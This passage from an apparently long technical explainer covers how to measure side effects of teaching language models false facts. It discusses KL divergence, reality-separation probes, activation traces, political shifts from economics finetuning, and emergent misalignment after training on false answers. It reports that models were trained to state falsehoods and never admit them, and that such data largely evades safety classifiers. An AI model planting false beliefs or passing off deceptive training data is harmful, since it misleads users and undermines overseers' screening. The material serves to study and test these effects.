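where the sum covers every word the model could write next. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical. It grows as the trained model gives less probability to the words that the original model favoured.

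Here is an invented example for the question "In which city is the Louvre?", with only three possible words:

| Next word | Original model | After teaching | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| London | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Florence | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.086 |

The divergence is 0.28, and it would have been 0.26 if "London" had gained the extra probability instead of "Florence". The divergence therefore shows that the probabilities changed but gives very little information about which word gained.

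Top-k overlap is a simpler measure: the share of the k most likely words that the two models have in common. In the example, the most likely word is "Paris" for both models, so the top-1 overlap is 100%. The two most likely words change from "Paris" and "London" to "Paris" and "Florence", so the top-2 overlap is 50%.

A large change can be harmless. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "Paris" 90% of the time and with "The" (as in "The Louvre is in Paris") 10% of the time, and training swaps the two percentages. Every answer is still correct, but the divergence is 1.76, about six times as large as in the Florence example, and the top-1 overlap is zero.

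A small average can also hide serious changes. Suppose ten answers out of 1,000 have flipped, each with a divergence of 3, and the other 990 each have a divergence of 0.01. The average is about 0.04, so this model would look better than one with a divergence of 0.05 on every question and no flipped answers. Besides the average, testers should report the highest divergences and read the answers that produced them.

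KL divergence can provide an upper limit on contamination but not a lower one, because harmless rewording also raises it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the probability of any outcome can't have changed by more than √(D/2), where D is the divergence. In the Florence example, this limit is 0.37 and the actual change is 0.30. To apply the limit to whole answers, the tester has to add up the divergence at every word and average the total over answers that the original model would write. If the result for a question is 0.02, the probability of any kind of answer can't have risen by more than 10 percentage points, even if nobody thought to look for that kind.

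### What these measures show about editing methods

Huang, Liu and colleagues used both measures to compare editing methods on Llama 3 8B. They sampled 200 edits from CounterFact and 200 from zsRE, then compared the original and edited models on questions the edits should not affect. Their own method, JNO, plans each edit together with related facts that should change and others that should not, and rejects the edit if the planned change looks unreliable. AlphaEdit and SUIT restrict the directions in which an edit can move the weights, and GLAME uses a database of linked facts to work out what else should change.

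| Method | CounterFact, divergence | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, divergence | zsRE, top-1 overlap | zsRE, top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.62 | 71.4% | 0.93 | 32.4% | 64.1% |
| GLAME | 0.56 | 73.4% | 0.83 | 35.8% | 66.2% |
| SUIT | 0.49 | 75.1% | 0.72 | 38.5% | 68.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.43 | 77.4% | 0.62 | 45.1% | 71.7% |
| JNO without its gate | 0.37 | 80.5% | 0.24 | 67.4% | 85.3% |
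| JNO | 0.32 | 83.6% | 0.15 | 76.8% | 90.1% |

The row without the gate is the fairer comparison with the other methods, because a rejected edit leaves the model unchanged and so can't cause leakage. JNO still changed the distributions least.

On zsRE, MEMIT changed the most likely next word on more than half of the questions but kept about seven of the ten most likely words. Some of the changes may be swaps between words that were already close in probability, such as two ways of starting the same answer. The scores alone aren't enough to tell how many of the changes are errors.

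MEMIT's results also differ from those in the main CounterFact experiment, where only 47.4% of its neighbourhood prompts still favoured the correct answer over the taught one, the lowest share among these five methods. AlphaEdit scored 65.6%, even though its divergence was higher than MEMIT's. The difference may arise because MEMIT did much more damage over the main experiment's 2,000 edits than over the 200 used here, or because the neighbourhood score compares only two words. Running both measures on the same edited model would help to settle this.

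None of these figures shows what caused a change, so a tester needs a comparison model here too.

### Asking what is real

Training a model on confident documents about things that never happened might make it more willing to believe in other things that don't exist. Peter Nutter and colleagues devised a test for this in 2026, and Sutradhar and Roger applied it to Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They asked, for example, "Is the Ondari River real or fictional?" and supplied the start of the answer, "It is". They then read off the probabilities of the next word and calculated

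p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

They averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts (the general instructions a model receives before a conversation). The reality separation score is the average p for 24 real entities minus the average p for 24 fictional ones. A score of 1 means the model separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all.

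They ran the test with two sets of fictional entities. One set consisted of famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, and the other of invented names that the model had never seen, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite. Each had a real partner of the same type, so Hogwarts went with Eton College and the Ondari with the Irrawaddy. The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each taught one false fact:

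| Fictional entities | Model | Average p, real | Average p, fictional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | SDF on one fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous | Trained to believe facts in a tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Trained to believe facts in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

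The SDF models lost about a third of their separation on invented entities. Their confidence in the real partners of those entities didn't fall (it stayed between 0.946 and 0.963 across all three models), so all of the loss came from accepting things that don't exist. A test with questions only about real rivers and minerals would have missed this loss. It also didn't show up on three capability benchmarks, including MMLU, where scores stayed within the margin of error.

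Part of the effect may be a general preference for the word "real". Subtracting one average from the other is supposed to cancel such a preference, but the average for real entities started so close to 1 that the preference could barely raise it. A tester could check for this by also asking a question whose wrong answer is "no", such as "Is the Ondari River imaginary?".

It is also unclear whether the damage occurred because the taught facts were false. Synthetic documents often contain many unfamiliar names and details, and a model trained on documents written just as confidently about obscure but real things might also become more credulous. Testing this would require a comparison model trained on true documents. The model trained to believe facts in a tag did better than the SDF models, but it was also taught roughly a thousand facts instead of one, some of its documents stated true facts,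 and its training data included ordinary instructions with the original model's answers. Any of these differences could explain why it did better.

Questions about invented names make good probes because the correct answer is always "fictional" and the original model almost always gives it. A tester could count the names that switch to "real" and subtract the number that switch in a comparison model. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it is the minimum number of names in that set that leakage affected. The average of 0.343 could mean that the models fully accepted a third of the names or that they gave every name about a one-in-three chance of being real, so it can't be used as this count.

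### Traces in the model's internal activity

A taught topic can also affect how a model processes text before it writes anything. Minder and colleagues measured this by comparing activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token:

1. They ran the original and trained models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the training topic.
2. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
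3. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences at each position.

They then used two techniques to interpret the average differences. The first is to insert a difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words come out. For a small Gemma model taught false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". The second, steering, is to add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model produced something like a cake recipe.

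To test how much these traces reveal, GPT-5 received the results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover, and GPT-5 scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

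The method reveals the topic of the training well, but it doesn't show whether the taught fact was false, because accurate documents about baking would presumably leave a baking trace too. The method could also miss a leak that affects only certain questions. If a model gives wrong locations for Paris museums but treats all other text normally, the average over thousands of random web pages will hardly change.

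#### Mixing in other text

Minder and colleagues also tested how far unrelated text reduces the traces. They trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both kinds, GPT-5 could no longer identify more than the broad topic on average.

The effect of the web texts varied by model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of an untrained model with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B, a few words related to the topic still appeared with 80,000 web texts.

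#### Is a trace leakage if no answer changes?

Leakage is a change in an answer, so a trace alone doesn't count and can't raise the contamination floor. The steered answers don't count either, because Minder and colleagues steered the model as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent, and no ordinary user would see those answers.

But the traces are not always harmless. In two of the three models the researchers tested, removing the trace improved predictions of unrelated text, as mentioned earlier. The trace must therefore have been shifting the probabilities of words in that text, though perhaps by too little to change many answers. The results for the third model, a small Gemma, were unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

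A company that updates a fact in a chatbot can probably tolerate a trace that never shows up in its answers, but researchers who plant a false belief to test detection methods can't.

### Shifts in opinion

Narrow training can have surprising effects on a model's opinions and behaviour on other subjects. In the workshop paper *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers, all in dry academic prose, and checked with keyword filters and by hand that the answers stayed on topic. A judge then scored the political lean of each model's answers on other subjects.

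The right-leaning data moved answers to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning data moved them to the left. Answers shifted even on everyday topics such as holiday planning and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. Scores on a maths benchmark stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the shifts.

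The researchers also wrote 85 prompts that probed for extreme right-wing views and 85 for extreme left-wing views. These are the judge's average scores, where 0 means no extreme content and 1 is the maximum:

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning answers became more extreme on both sets and scored slightly higher on the left-wing one. This suggests it didn't simply adopt a right-wing identity. Many of the prompts push towards extreme answers, and the training may also have made the model more likely to comply with them. But on eight open questions that asked only for the model's opinion of a particular group, 28% of its answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's.

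The design is useful for leakage tests because the right-leaning and left-leaning models learned from the same questions, so a difference between them must come from the answers. Comparing them only with the original model would have been misleading, because even the balanced data moved the model to the right. The main pattern also appeared when the models chose between two fixed options, which required no judge.

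These datasets taught a slant rather than a fact, so the study shows how far the effects of training on one subject can spread, but not how often the effects of teaching a single fact would spread that far. The spread can also depend on tone. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the style of a wellness magazine without changing their content. On prompts that expressed dangerous delusions, the judge's score for how much the model pushed back fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

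They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity. If a model answers as if it were living in the century when people used those names, its answers about medicine or travel could be badly out of date without mentioning birds. Checking those answers against a list of the old bird names would miss the problem, just as checking an answer about where to go on holiday against a list of economic claims would turn up nothing.

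Mixing in generic data didn't remove the political shifts, but it did remove most of the internal traces that Minder and colleagues found. These results are compatible because the two studies used different models and training data. Still, a model could continue to behave differently after its internal trace is gone.

### False facts and harmful behaviour

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about false facts. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, with no harmful content, to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and used correct answers to the same questions as a comparison. For example, the mildest wrong answer to a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower is Madrid, and the most extreme says the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

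They then asked unrelated questions and measured how often the model's answers were misaligned, a broad category that covers harmful behaviour. Training on maths answers with the mildest errors led to a rate of 4%, and training on those with the worst errors led to a rate of over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had more strongly disbelieved the training answers. Standard tests showed little loss of ability.

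People rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, so a second experiment changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 recent events about which the original model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they produced three sets of training answers:

- In the true version, the model stated what really happened.
- In the instructed version, they told the model to answer according to a false outcome and never admit that it was false.
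- In the immersive version, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers. Models trained on the true version gave concerning answers no more often than the original model. The instructed version caused more misalignment than the immersive one for 11 of the 12 facts, even though both taught the model to state the same falsehood.

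The researchers think that belief explains the difference. They used a classifier on the model's activations to estimate how strongly it still represented the true outcome. Among models trained on the instructed version, those that represented the true outcome most strongly were also the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The fact about Pluto was an exception and produced more misalignment than this pattern would predict.

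This is a correlation across a dozen facts, which the researchers chose because the model was sure of the truth. The two false versions also differ in wording. The researchers didn't test SDF, whose documents resemble the immersive version more than the instructed one, so their result may apply more to finetuning on short answers than to the usual methods of implanting beliefs.

The true and false versions in the instructed pair differ only in the claim itself, so if misaligned answers are more common after the false version, the false claim is the likely cause, and the extra answers meet the definition of leakage. These answers may not mention the taught outcome, in which case checking for a list of taught values would miss them. Screening the training data for harmful content wouldn't have given a warning either. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, compared with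 at least 76% of datasets containing openly bad medical or financial advice.

### Turning surprises into probe questions

Open-ended tests find unexpected changes, but they rarely show how common a change is. To measure that, a tester has to turn the finding into ordinary probe questions.

Suppose a model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome writes a long description of the Louvre and says that a pope built its glass pyramid. The tester might suspect that the model now gives French monuments an Italian history. A good probe question would be "Which head of state commissioned the Louvre's glass pyramid?" The known answer is François Mitterrand, and the leak answer is a pope or an Italian leader. The tester would write a few dozen similar questions about other monuments and keep only those that the original model answers reliably.

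Opinion questions have no known answer, so they need a different format. Evaluators can offer two fixed choices, as Graham and colleagues did, and compare how often the taught model and a comparison model choose each one. They can also use requests that the original model almost always responds to in the same way, such as harmful requests that it refuses.

A tester can find some candidates before training the model. Graham and colleagues put five of the economics examples in the original model's prompt and found that its answers moved in the same direction as after finetuning, but not as far. A tester could put a few of the synthetic documents in the prompt and write questions about whatever changes in the answers. Steered answers can also suggest candidates, since they show which parts of the training topic the model brings up most readily.

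The tester must then try the new questions on a freshly trained model, because someone who reads hundreds of answers will notice patterns that arose by chance, including quirks of that training run. If 40 possible patterns each have an independent 5% chance of appearing by luck, the chance of seeing at least one is 87%.

The tester should therefore train a new model on the same fact with a different seed, along with a new comparison model. Suppose the first model credited popes or Italian leaders in 12 of 30 answers, the new model does so in 5, and the new comparison model never does. The leak is probably real, but 5 in 30 is the better estimate of how common it is on these questions. The first count is likely too high because the tester wrote the questions after noticing the first model make this mistake.
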